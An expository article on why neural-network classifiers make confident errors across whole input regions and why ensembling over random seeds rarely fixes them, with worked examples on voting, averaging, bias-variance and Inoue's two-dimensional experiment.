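# Confident errors from regions a classifier never learned, and why new random seeds rarely remove them

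## Errors near a boundary and errors across a whole region

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "hate speech" or "harmless" for a web page. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the rule for separating the classes from labelled examples. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match nearly all the labels. Many of the trained network's errors lie close to a border between classes that it has learned roughly correctly. Others fill a whole region of inputs that the network misclassifies, often with near-certainty. Training the network again tends to shift the errors near the border but leave those across the region in place.

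That near-certainty is a number the network computes. For an input $x$ it produces one score per class, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its confidence. A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same predicted class. A decision boundary is the border between two such regions, where the model assigns two classes about equal probability. With two classes, confidence at the boundary is 0.5.

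Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A single number, the seed, determines both, so training on the same data with different seeds gives slightly different networks. An ensemble combines several trained models by averaging their predictions or taking a vote. In the simplest ensembles, the models differ only by seed.

### Training data without white dogs

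*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates this training set perfectly, so the model may rely on colour alone and ignore noses, whiskers and eyes, which would also help to tell the animals apart. If it does, it labels one white dog after another "cat" with high confidence.

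This is a thought experiment, but a similar real case exists. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) studied a network trained on photographs that included no black cats and tested on photographs that did. The network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by the widest margin among its most confident predictions.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism visible. Suppose a network has boiled each photograph down to a brightness $b$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and reports the probability of "cat" as

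$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(b - t)}}$$

where $t$ is the brightness at which the boundary sits. Three seeds put the boundary at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53. A grey dog has brightness 0.49, a white dog 0.95.

| Probability of "cat" | $t = 0.48$ | $t = 0.50$ | $t = 0.53$ | Average | Ensemble's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.44 | dog (right) |
| White dog | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | cat (wrong) |

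The network with its boundary at 0.48 misclassifies the grey dog. This is a near-boundary error, meaning an error on an input close to a boundary that the model has learned roughly correctly. The network's confidence is low, the other two runs disagree with it, and averaging the three corrects the mistake. A few more labelled photographs of greyish animals would probably correct it too.

White dogs form a missed region, a region of inputs where the classifier almost always gives the wrong class. Its confidence there is close to 1 because no learned boundary passes nearby. All three runs give the same wrong answer, and so does their average. A remedy has to change something the runs share, such as the training photographs, the features, or the size and form of the network.

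The arithmetic assumes that every run comes to rely on brightness, which isn't guaranteed. Whiskers also separate the training photographs, and a run that relied on them would classify white dogs correctly. Which feature a run uses depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others when several fit the data. If the bias toward brightness is strong, every seed will produce a run that relies on it, but if it is weak, runs will disagree about white dogs, and an ensemble might reveal the problem or even give the right answer. The claim that new seeds cannot remove a missed region is therefore an empirical claim about how strong such biases usually are.

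*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) treats the trained weights as a function of the data and the seed, and concludes that an ensemble over seeds captures only the uncertainty from randomness in training. Training each model on a fresh random sample of the training set also captures some of the uncertainty from having finite data. That would still help little with white dogs, because no sample of the training photographs contains one.

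### Why confidence is high far from a boundary

The softmax formula has no term for the truth. In the two-class case its content is almost entirely geometric, as a proof in Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, shows for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a flat boundary. The probability of a class is

$$\frac{e^{\beta d}}{1 + e^{\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is the signed distance from the input to the boundary and $\beta$ is a steepness. Confidence is therefore distance from the boundary on a stretched scale. If the boundary is in the wrong place, or if a boundary that ought to exist is missing, the distance is still large and the confidence still high.

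Training makes this worse, because when a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, a larger $\beta$ always fits them better, so training keeps making the curve steeper. In the brightness example, with the boundary at 0.50, raising the steepness from 10 to 20 to better fit the training examples, which are all black dogs or pale cats, also raises the white dog's probability of being a cat from 0.989 to 0.9999.

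*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up an input can drive a deep network's confidence toward 1. The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units, which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided cells, and within each cell every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays inside a single cell, where the scores change along straight lines. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes in that cell, one score's lead over the rest grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1.

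This property depends on the network's form. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, whose units respond to closeness to stored training examples, instead drifts towards equal probabilities far from the data. They note that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

On real images, however, softmax confidence does a fair job of telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, as Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. A common score for this is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, plain softmax gives 75% to 99% depending on the dataset and network, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. Their explanation is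 that a deep network keeps mainly the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually activates these features weakly or in unusual combinations, so it lands near a boundary in the network's last layer.

When softmax confidence did fail, Pearce and colleagues found that the failure came more from overlap than from extrapolation, meaning that the unfamiliar images produced last-layer features much like those of training images. The white dog is an extreme example, because a network that keeps only colour represents it exactly as it represents a white cat. Confidence depends on distance in the network's own features, so an ordinary photograph of a pet can produce a more confident error than a picture of static.

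Softmax also discards information about the overall size of the scores, because it depends only on the differences between them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified one correctly with confidence 1.0 and misclassified the other with confidence 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. A quantity that also depends on the scores' overall size, $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, was 32.49 for the correctly classified image and 14.08 for the misclassified one. The pair is an illustration, but across the test set the quantity tends to fall as images get harder. It would not help with a white dog whose features match a white cat's exactly, because all the scores would match too.

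### Inoue's two causes

The link between these confident errors and ensembles comes from a paper about saving computation. In *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, Inoue (2019) studied when an ensemble can stop early because further predictions will not change the answer. Averaging a hundred predictions takes a hundred times as much computation as making one, and the image network GoogLeNet had averaged up to 1,008 per image. Inoue had noticed on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, that a second network hardly ever corrected the first one's most confident mistakes.

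His method adds predictions one at a time and stops once the leading class is ahead of all the others combined by a statistically safe margin. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, it used an average of 1.92 predictions per image and had an error rate of 6.34%, while the full ensemble used 20 predictions per image and had an error rate of 6.23%. If later predictions had often corrected confident errors, stopping this early would have reduced accuracy far more. The result is only indirect evidence about seeds, because the 20 predictions came from two networks, each applied to ten crops of the image.

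Inoue gives two causes for the errors that ensembling does not fix. The first is limited expressiveness, or capacity, which means that a model of that size and form cannot represent the missing boundary. He illustrates this with a small network on a two-dimensional task. The second is a data gap, meaning too little training data in a small region, which can cause errors even in a highly capable network. White dogs are an example of a data gap, and the model's inductive bias determines how it classifies them. Inoue claims only that a new seed "typically" does not help.

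### Meek's four types of error

Meek had already sorted prediction errors by their source, with definitions precise enough to prove that the categories cover every error. The definitions refer to a training set, a set of features and a learning algorithm. To classify an error on an input outside the training set, Meek adds that input with its correct label, retrains, and examines the result.

| Type | Definition | A white-dog case |
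|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling error | A training example carries the wrong label, which the classifier may then reproduce | The training set contains white dogs tagged "cat" |
| Representation error | No classifier that the algorithm could produce from these features gets every training example right | The model receives colour and nothing else, so some white dogs and white cats are identical to it |
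| Learner error | Such a classifier exists, but the algorithm returns a different one | White dogs are in the training set and the features suffice, yet training settles on colour |
| Boundary error | Retraining with the example added gives a classifier that gets the enlarged training set right | The training set has no white dogs, and adding one cures the error on it |

Meek's term "boundary error" can be misleading. It means an error that adding the example to the training data would fix, regardless of the example's distance from a decision boundary. The white dog at 0.9999 confidence can be a boundary error in this sense, and so can the grey dog at 0.55. Most errors from data gaps are boundary errors.

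Missed regions therefore fall under several of Meek's types. Those caused by limited capacity are representation errors, and those caused by data gaps are usually boundary errors. A classifier can also miss a region through learner error, which Meek divides in two. In an optimisation error, some classifier that fits all the training examples scores better on the training objective than the learned one, but the algorithm failed to find it. In an objective error, every classifier that fits them scores worse than the learned one, for instance because the objective penalises large weights and fitting a handful of white dogs would add more penalty than it removes error.

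A different seed may well avoid an optimisation error, since that kind of error can depend on where training started, but it cannot remove a representation error. Attributing a missed region to limited capacity requires showing that no network of that size and form could represent the boundary. Failure to learn the boundary in a few training runs is much weaker evidence.

Meek's test also applies to only one input at a time. Adding one photograph of a white dog to the training data may correct the error on that photograph but leave most other white dogs misclassified. And if one photograph among thousands barely changes the weights, the retrained network may still get it wrong, so the error counts as a learner error by definition even though it comes from a gap in the data. The types are most useful for choosing a remedy: correcting the label, adding a feature or using a richer model, changing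 the training, or adding data.

### Unknown unknowns and wrong labels

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls confident errors "unknown unknowns", a phrase borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". The researchers paid people to find web pages that would fool a hate-speech classifier, and contrasted the resulting "big misses" with the "near misses" that ordinary sampling found close to the boundary. The big misses shared patterns. A new model trained on them could tell the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well, which would have been unlikely if the errors were unrelated. That model was of little use on the near misses.

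The term is broader than "missed region". Maurer and Bennette object that the usual definition counts any error above a fixed confidence, often as low as 0.65, even though some such errors are bound to occur. If a model is right 95% of the time when it reports 0.95, about 50 of every thousand such predictions should be wrong, and those mistakes are not evidence of a defect. In a missed region, the model may report a confidence of 0.99 and be wrong on nearly every prediction.

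A confident error may also be a correct prediction scored against a wrong test label, and it can then be marked wrong under every seed. For example, one ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Meek's mislabelling error is different because it concerns wrong training labels, which do mislead the model.

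Label errors are common in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs on which researchers usually test. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining mistakes of a few top models by hand and found that nearly half were not mistakes, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

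Errors that many models share are the most suspect, because the label itself may be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the same images and found 1,892 that every one of them got wrong. Of those with a settled new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all images by Guo's count. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11%, or 204 images, showed a single correctly labelled object that no model named. The 66 networks differ in design as well as seed, so they are less likely to agree than reruns of one network, yet most of the errors they all shared came from wrong labels rather than a common blind spot.

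## What mathematics says about voting and averaging over seeds

The per-input error rate, $e(x)$, is the share of seeds whose models misclassify input $x$ when the training data, network design and training method are fixed. In the brightness example, one of the three runs misclassified the grey dog and all three misclassified the white dog, so the rough estimates of $e(x)$ are 1/3 and 1. In a two-class task, $e(x)$ alone determines how likely a majority vote of any size is to get $x$ wrong.

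### Majority votes

Let five models vote on an input, each trained with its own seed. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong. Each seed is a separate random draw, so the binomial formula gives the chance of a wrong majority:

$$10e^3(1-e)^2 + 5e^4(1-e) + e^5$$

For $e = 0.3$ the terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which sum to 0.16. For $e = 0.7$ the sum is 0.84, and for $e = 1$ it is exactly 1.

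| $e(x)$ | One model wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Voting reduces error where $e(x)$ is below one half and increases it where $e(x)$ is above one half. Where $e(x) = 1$, voting has no effect because every model gives the same wrong answer.

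The Marquis de Condorcet published this result for juries in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a jury becomes more reliable as it grows, approaching certainty. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, adding jurors makes the jury less reliable. The number of jurors must be odd, because when ties are possible, a larger jury isn't always more reliable.

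For one input and one training set, networks retrained with independent seeds cast independent votes, even though their errors overlap heavily across many inputs. The overlap arises because $e(x)$ is high for some inputs and low for others, so a mistake by one model is a sign that the input is hard and that a second model will probably get it wrong too. In a missed region, Condorcet's independence condition therefore still holds, but the networks fail the condition that each juror be right more often than wrong.

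Some errors near the boundary also remain after a vote. When the models differ only in where they place a single threshold, as in the brightness example, a majority vote is equivalent to using the median threshold, which was 0.50. A dog of brightness 0.515 is on the wrong side of two of the three thresholds, so the vote labels it a cat. Averaging the models' probabilities gives the same label, with a probability of 0.56.

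### Error over a whole test set

An ensemble's error rate on a test set is the average of these curves over all the inputs, and it can fall and then rise as the ensemble grows. Probst and Boulesteix (2017), in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees*, showed this for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that each learn from a random resample of the training data. In one of their examples, a single tree has error rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.55 and 0.6 on six inputs, so it gets 27.5% of them wrong on average. A vote of five trees gets 22.8% wrong, because the four easy inputs improve quickly. A vote of 25 gets 25.7% wrong, and the error then climbs towards 33.3%, the rate when the vote is always wrong on the two hard inputs and right on the others.

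Probst and Boulesteix then grew forests of 2,000 trees on 149 real two-class datasets, 1,000 times each with different seeds. On 15 datasets, nearly all of them small, the error rate rose by at least 0.005 after its lowest point. They still recommend large forests, since the rise was usually less than 0.01. The rise comes from inputs with $e(x)$ slightly above one half. Inputs with $e(x)$ near 1 hardly contribute to it, because a single tree already gets them wrong. A missed region therefore adds a constant to the whole curve and cannot be detected from the curve's shape.

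Theisen, Kim and colleagues note in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a vote can at most double the average member's error rate. A vote is wrong only on inputs where at least half the members are wrong. If members err on 10% of inputs on average, then at least half of them can be wrong together on at most 20% of inputs. This limit is reachable in principle. If $e(x)$ is 0.51 on a fifth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, the average model is wrong 10.2% of the time and a vote over very many models is wrong 20% of the time.

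Such cases are rare. Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble competent if inputs with $e(x)$ somewhat below one half are at least as common as inputs with $e(x)$ equally far above it. They prove that voting never raises the overall error rate of a competent ensemble, and the condition held in the ensembles they checked. But an ensemble can be competent and still miss a small region completely, as long as it does well elsewhere. It may therefore beat its members on average and still miss the same regions they do.

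They also prove that, in a competent ensemble, the relative fall in error from voting is at most the rate at which two members disagree divided by the members' average error rate. Inputs that every member gets wrong in the same way raise the error rate without adding disagreement, so they lower this limit. In the experiments, ensembles of networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly gained less from voting than ensembles of smaller networks. Tree ensembles, however, gained a lot even when each tree fitted the data perfectly.

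### Bias and variance

For models that predict a number, the squared error separates neatly into a part that averaging reduces and a part that it leaves alone. Let $y^*$ be the best possible prediction at $x$, $f$ the prediction of one trained model, and $\bar f$ the mean of $f$ over all the models that training might have produced. Then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + (y^* - \bar f)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(f - \bar f)^2\right]$$

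The noise is unpredictable variation in the answer itself. The squared bias measures how far the typical model is from the best prediction, and the variance measures how much the models scatter around the typical one.

Averaging $M$ models leaves the bias unchanged, because an average of $M$ predictions that each have mean $\bar f$ also has mean $\bar f$. The effect on the variance depends on how correlated the models are. Suppose each has variance $s^2$ and each pair has correlation $r$. Their sum has variance $Ms^2 + M(M-1)rs^2$, and dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

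$$r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{M}$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $r = 0.6$, the variance is 1 for one model, 0.68 for five and 0.604 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.6. This formula is standard, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) uses it to support the usual advice to make the models as uncorrelated as possible. However, a random forest decorrelates its trees by letting each tree choose from only some of the possible splits at every branching, and *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) points out that this can increase the bias of every tree, and so of the forest.

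Even with independent seeds, $r$ can be above zero, because the formula treats the training set as random too, and the peculiarities of a training set affect every model trained on it. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that $r$ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the training set. The rest comes from the seed, and only that part shrinks as $M$ grows.

Most people have one training set and cannot draw another. With the data fixed, $r$ is zero and averaging can remove all the remaining variance, but the effects of the training set's peculiarities now count as bias. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove that estimates from a single training set overstate the bias and understate the variance by the same amount. For example, if someone collected pet photographs at random many times, some collections would include white dogs and others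 would not, so part of the error on white dogs would be variance. If they had only one collection, with no white dogs in it, and changed only the seed, nearly all of that error would count as bias.

The per-input error rate fits into this scheme. Score a vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The mean score over seeds is $e$, the squared bias is $e^2$ and the variance is $e(1-e)$. The expected squared error of the average of $M$ votes is then

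$$e^2 + \frac{e(1-e)}{M}$$

At $e = 0.7$, the squared error is 0.70 for one model and 0.53 for five, and it approaches 0.49 as more models vote. At $e = 1$ it is 1 however many models vote. Going from one model to five at $e = 0.7$ therefore lowers the squared error, even though it raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.84, as the earlier table shows.

### Why classification is less tidy

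The two measures diverge because only one is convex. A measure of error is convex if the error of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate errors. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A count of mistakes is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that under a convex measure, adding a member never makes the ensemble worse on average. When the measure is a count of mistakes, large ensembles keep improving as they grow on inputs where the prediction they converge to is right, and keep getting worse on inputs where it is wrong.

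The limiting prediction is the average over infinitely many ensemble members. It is a fixed function of the training data and method, and a larger ensemble estimates it more precisely. In one experiment, a network learned to tell melanomas from a benign skin growth, and switching off random units at each prediction turned it into an ensemble. Accuracy on the whole test set showed no clear trend as the ensemble grew, but it rose steadily on images where the limiting prediction was right and fell steadily on the rest. Cross-entropy improved in both groups, so a team that watched only cross-entropy would see steady progress even on images that the ensemble was getting wrong more and more often.

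*Understanding Random Forests* presents a formula, due to Jerome Friedman in 1997, for how bias and variance combine in a two-class task. Let $\mu$ be the mean probability that the models give the true class and $\sigma$ the standard deviation around it. If the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of a wrong prediction is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose $\mu = 0.4$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ the model is wrong 69% of the time. Averaging four independent models halves $\sigma$ and raises this to 84%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 98%. With $\mu = 0.6$ the same steps lower the error from 31% to 16% to 2%, even though 0.6 may be a badly biased estimate of a probability that is really close to 1. Bias does no damage to a classification until it carries the mean across 0.5.

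Averaging can also change the bias if the error measure is cross-entropy. Gupta and colleagues explain that bias then depends on a different kind of typical prediction, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In their example, models output either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.4), equally often. The typical prediction for the first class is 0.710 for single models and 0.705 for averages of two. Averaging therefore makes the bias slightly worse if the first class is the true one and slightly better if the second is. Averaging the logarithms instead of the probabilities leaves the bias unchanged.

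The rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged therefore does not apply to the usual way of combining classifiers, which in practice tends to lower bias. When Gupta and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, plain averaging over seeds lowered the estimated bias, but lowered the variance considerably more. On CIFAR-100, mixing networks of 28, 40 and 52 layers lowered the bias much further than using more seeds at one depth.

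Neither effect is much help with the white dog, because probabilities near 0.0001 average to something near 0.0001 by either method.

### A ceiling for rules that pick one member's answer

Many ways of combining models end by outputting an answer that some member gave. A majority vote does this, and so does a weighted vote or a program that sends each input to the model it expects to do best. The all-wrong rate, the share of inputs that every model in the group gets wrong, sets a limit for all of them:

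$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{all-wrong rate}$$

The ceiling holds because, on an input that every member gets wrong, any rule that picks one of their answers must pick a wrong one. Chen (2026) measured the all-wrong rate across 67 language models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and credits the ceiling to earlier work by Ludmila Kuncheva. The ceiling implies that picking among answers can improve on the best single model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate.

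For models that differ only by seed, the expected all-wrong rate of $M$ models is the average of $e(x)^M$ over the inputs. As $M$ grows, this approaches the share of inputs with $e(x) = 1$. The ceiling can be far above the accuracy that a vote reaches. Where $e(x) = 0.9$, five models are all wrong 59% of the time, but fifty are all wrong only 0.5% of the time. With fifty models, these inputs therefore barely lower the ceiling, even though a vote of the fifty still gets them wrong almost every time.

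It would be convenient to work out the all-wrong rate from how often pairs of models fail together, since researchers commonly report the correlation between two models' errors. (This correlation is taken across inputs. The $r$ in the variance formula describes a single input, across seeds and training sets.) Chen shows that it can't be done for three or more models. His example, laid out here on four equally common inputs, has two groups of three models:

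| Input | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | models 1 and 2 | model 1 |
| 3 | models 1 and 3 | model 2 |
| 4 | models 2 and 3 | model 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the inputs and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the all-wrong rate is 0% in group A and 25% in group B. Despite its lower all-wrong rate, group A has the less accurate majority vote. It is right on only 25% of inputs, far below its ceiling of 100%, while group B's is right on 75%, which is its ceiling.

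Chen also analyses a simple model of shared failure that describes missed regions well. On a fraction $\pi$ of inputs all the models fail together, and on the rest each fails independently with probability $a$. The all-wrong rate of $M$ models is then

$$\pi + (1-\pi)a^M$$

With $\pi = 0.03$ and $a = 0.05$, each model is wrong 7.9% of the time, and the correlation between two models' errors is a seemingly moderate 0.36. The all-wrong rate is 3.2% for two models and 3.0% for five or more. A common statistical model that spreads the dependence smoothly across inputs, fitted to the same error rates and pairwise correlation, would predict an all-wrong rate that keeps falling towards zero as models are added. The only reliable way to find the rate is to count the inputs on which every model fails, which requires correct labels.

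### When averaging succeeds and voting fails

Averaging probabilities takes account of how confident each model is, which a vote ignores. Suppose 30% of seeds lead to models that give the true class 0.99, and the other 70% lead to models that give it 0.40. Here $e(x) = 0.7$, so a large vote is almost certainly wrong. The average over all seeds is

$$0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.7 \times 0.40 = 0.577$$

which is right. A small ensemble benefits too. One model at 0.99 and four at 0.40 average 0.518, so an average of five is right whenever at least one of them is of the better kind. That happens 83% of the time, while a vote of five is right only 16% of the time.

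This works because the mistaken models had low confidence. If they give the true class a probability of 0.40, averaging succeeds when more than about 17% of the models give it 0.99. If the mistaken models give it 0.0001, as with the white dog, more than half of the models have to be right, just as they would in a majority vote.

With three or more classes, an average can choose a class that no member chose. If one model outputs (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and another outputs (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), they choose the first and third classes, but their average is (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), which favours the second. If the second class is the true one, the average is right on an input that both members got wrong. The ceiling does not apply here, because the output is not any member's answer. A vote over several classes can also be right when most members are wrong, since the true class needs only more votes than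 any other class. If 40% of models are right and the rest split evenly among three wrong classes, the true class wins even though $e(x) = 0.6$.

Neither voting nor averaging can correct an error if every member makes the same one. If every member ranks the same wrong class first, each gives that class more probability than the true one, so their average does too, however confident the members are. If a few members disagree, they are less able to correct the average when the others are more confident in the shared wrong class.

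An ensemble can produce a boundary that none of its members could represent, which is relevant to Inoue's first cause, limited capacity. *Understanding Random Forests*, following Thomas Dietterich, lists this among the standard reasons why ensembles work. For example, a vote among classifiers that are each limited to one straight line can produce a boundary with corners. Several small networks together may therefore correctly classify a region that none of them has the capacity to classify alone. But in a two-class vote over seeds, the earlier arithmetic still applies at every point. The ensemble's boundary lies where $e(x)$ crosses one half, so the extra flexibility helps only where most seeds already give the right class. Most seeds can be right at every point of a region that no member covers alone only if different seeds cover different parts of it.

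### Restarting and keeping the best run

Retraining has another use, which is to train many times and keep one good model. The arithmetic is quite different, because a single success is enough. If $e(x) = 0.98$, the chance that at least one of fifty restarts gets $x$ right is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A vote among the same fifty models would typically go 49 to 1 against the right answer. It takes 149 restarts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If $e(x) = 1$, no number of restarts is enough.

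A single successful run could correct the errors across a whole region. Suppose 2% of runs on the pet photographs rely on whiskers and the other 98% on colour. Someone who could identify a whisker run would fix the problem with white dogs without changing the data or the network.

The whisker run is hard to identify. A test set collected in the same way as the training photographs has no white dogs either, so whisker runs and colour runs may score equally well on both. If they do, choosing among the fifty by test accuracy is the same as picking at random, with a 2% chance of getting a whisker run. A few white dogs in a large test set would hardly change this. If 10 of 10,000 test photographs show white dogs, classifying all of them correctly adds 0.1 percentage points to the accuracy, which ordinary variation between seeds can easily hide.

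A few labelled examples from the region would be enough to tell which runs classify it correctly. A run that gets 95% of white dogs right has a 77% chance of classifying all five in a sample of five correctly, while a run that gets 5% right has a chance of about 3 in 10 million. But someone has to know that white dogs are the problem before collecting the photographs, and anyone who has the photographs could add them to the training set instead.

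Even if fifty seeds in a row get an input wrong, another seed might get it right. By the same arithmetic, fifty straight failures happen 36% of the time when $e(x) = 0.98$. At the usual 5% significance level, fifty failures rule out only values of $e(x)$ below about 0.94.

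## A two-dimensional task in which a small network misses a region

The white dog example is invented, but Inoue's paper contains a small real one, a task with two inputs that is simple enough to draw and check by hand.

### Inoue's experiment

Each input is a point $(x, y)$ in the unit square. Class A has two parts. One is a small corner where $x$ and $y$ are both at most 0.2. The other is a larger area where $x + y$ is at least 1.2 and $x$ and $y$ are both at least 0.4. Every other point belongs to class B, including the broad band that separates the two parts.

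The network has one layer of hidden units between its inputs and its single output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$, adds a constant, and passes the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Large weights make the climb steep, and the unit then behaves like a switch that is on at one side of a straight line and off at the other. The output unit treats the hidden units' values $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in the same way:

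$$p_A = \sigma(v_1 h_1 + \dots + v_n h_n - c)$$

The network predicts class A when the weighted sum exceeds the threshold $c$.

Inoue trained the network on 1,000 random points for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. He used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few examples.

With 10 hidden units, the network learned the larger area but missed the corner. It assigned points in the corner to class B with almost 100% probability, and retraining with other seeds did not change this. The border of the larger area was blurred and its shape varied from run to run, so averaging several runs can reduce the errors there. With 100 hidden units, the network also learned the corner. Inoue attributes the smaller network's failure to "poor expressiveness".

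The corner makes up one eighth of class A, a figure Inoue does not calculate. Its area is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the larger area of class A is a square of side 0.6 with a triangle cut off, $0.36 - 0.08 = 0.28$. If the training points were spread evenly, about 40 of the 1,000 fell in the corner, give or take six. That is a modest number but hardly a data gap, and Inoue says that the corner had enough training samples.

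A network that misses the whole corner gets at least 4% of evenly spread test points wrong, however well it does elsewhere. The same is true of any ensemble of such networks. For example, if the blurred border makes each network misclassify another 3% of points, a large ensemble might reduce the error from 7% to a little over 4%.

### Whether ten units can represent the corner

Inoue's evidence for poor expressiveness, that 10 units failed where 100 succeeded, is indirect. Whether 10 units can represent these classes depends only on whether suitable weights exist, so a direct test is to try to write some down. The calculations below are not Inoue's.

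One hidden unit is too few. Its value changes in only one direction across the square, so the network assigns class A to one side of a straight line, to the whole square, or to none of it. The points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) both belong to class A. Any such region that contains both also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to class B because its coordinates add up to only 1.0, so no choice of weights classifies all three points correctly.

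Five units are enough. Let them be steep switches that turn on under these conditions, with these output weights:

| Unit | On when | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x \le 0.2$ | 1.5 |
| 2 | $y \le 0.2$ | 1.5 |
| 3 | $x + y \ge 1.2$ | 1 |
| 4 | $x \ge 0.4$ | 1 |
| 5 | $y \ge 0.4$ | 1 |

With the threshold at 2.75, every possible combination comes out right:

| Position of the point | Weighted sum | Predicted class |
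|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates at most 0.2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | A |
| One at most 0.2, the other between 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.5 | B |
| One at most 0.2, the other at least 0.4 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | B |
| Both between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | B |
| One between 0.2 and 0.4, the other at least 0.4 | 1 or 2 | B |
| Both at least 0.4, sum below 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B |
| Both at least 0.4, sum at least 1.2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | A |

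Unit 3 stays off in the third row, where it would otherwise raise the total to 3.5. One coordinate there is at most 0.2 and the other is below 1, so their sum never reaches 1.2.

Sigmoid units approximate perfect switches closely enough to give the same class except in thin strips around the switching values. With perfect switches, the weighted sum is always at least 0.25 from the threshold. If each sigmoid has a slope of 320, then at any point at least 0.01 away from all five switching values, each unit is within 0.04 of fully on or fully off. Together the five can shift the sum by less than 0.24, which is too little to change the class. Steeper slopes narrow the uncertain strips, and multiplying the output weights and the threshold by a large number makes the network as confident as one likes.

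A network with ten units can copy these five units and set the output weights of the other five to zero. Inoue's network could therefore represent the corner, so its failure to learn the corner came from training.

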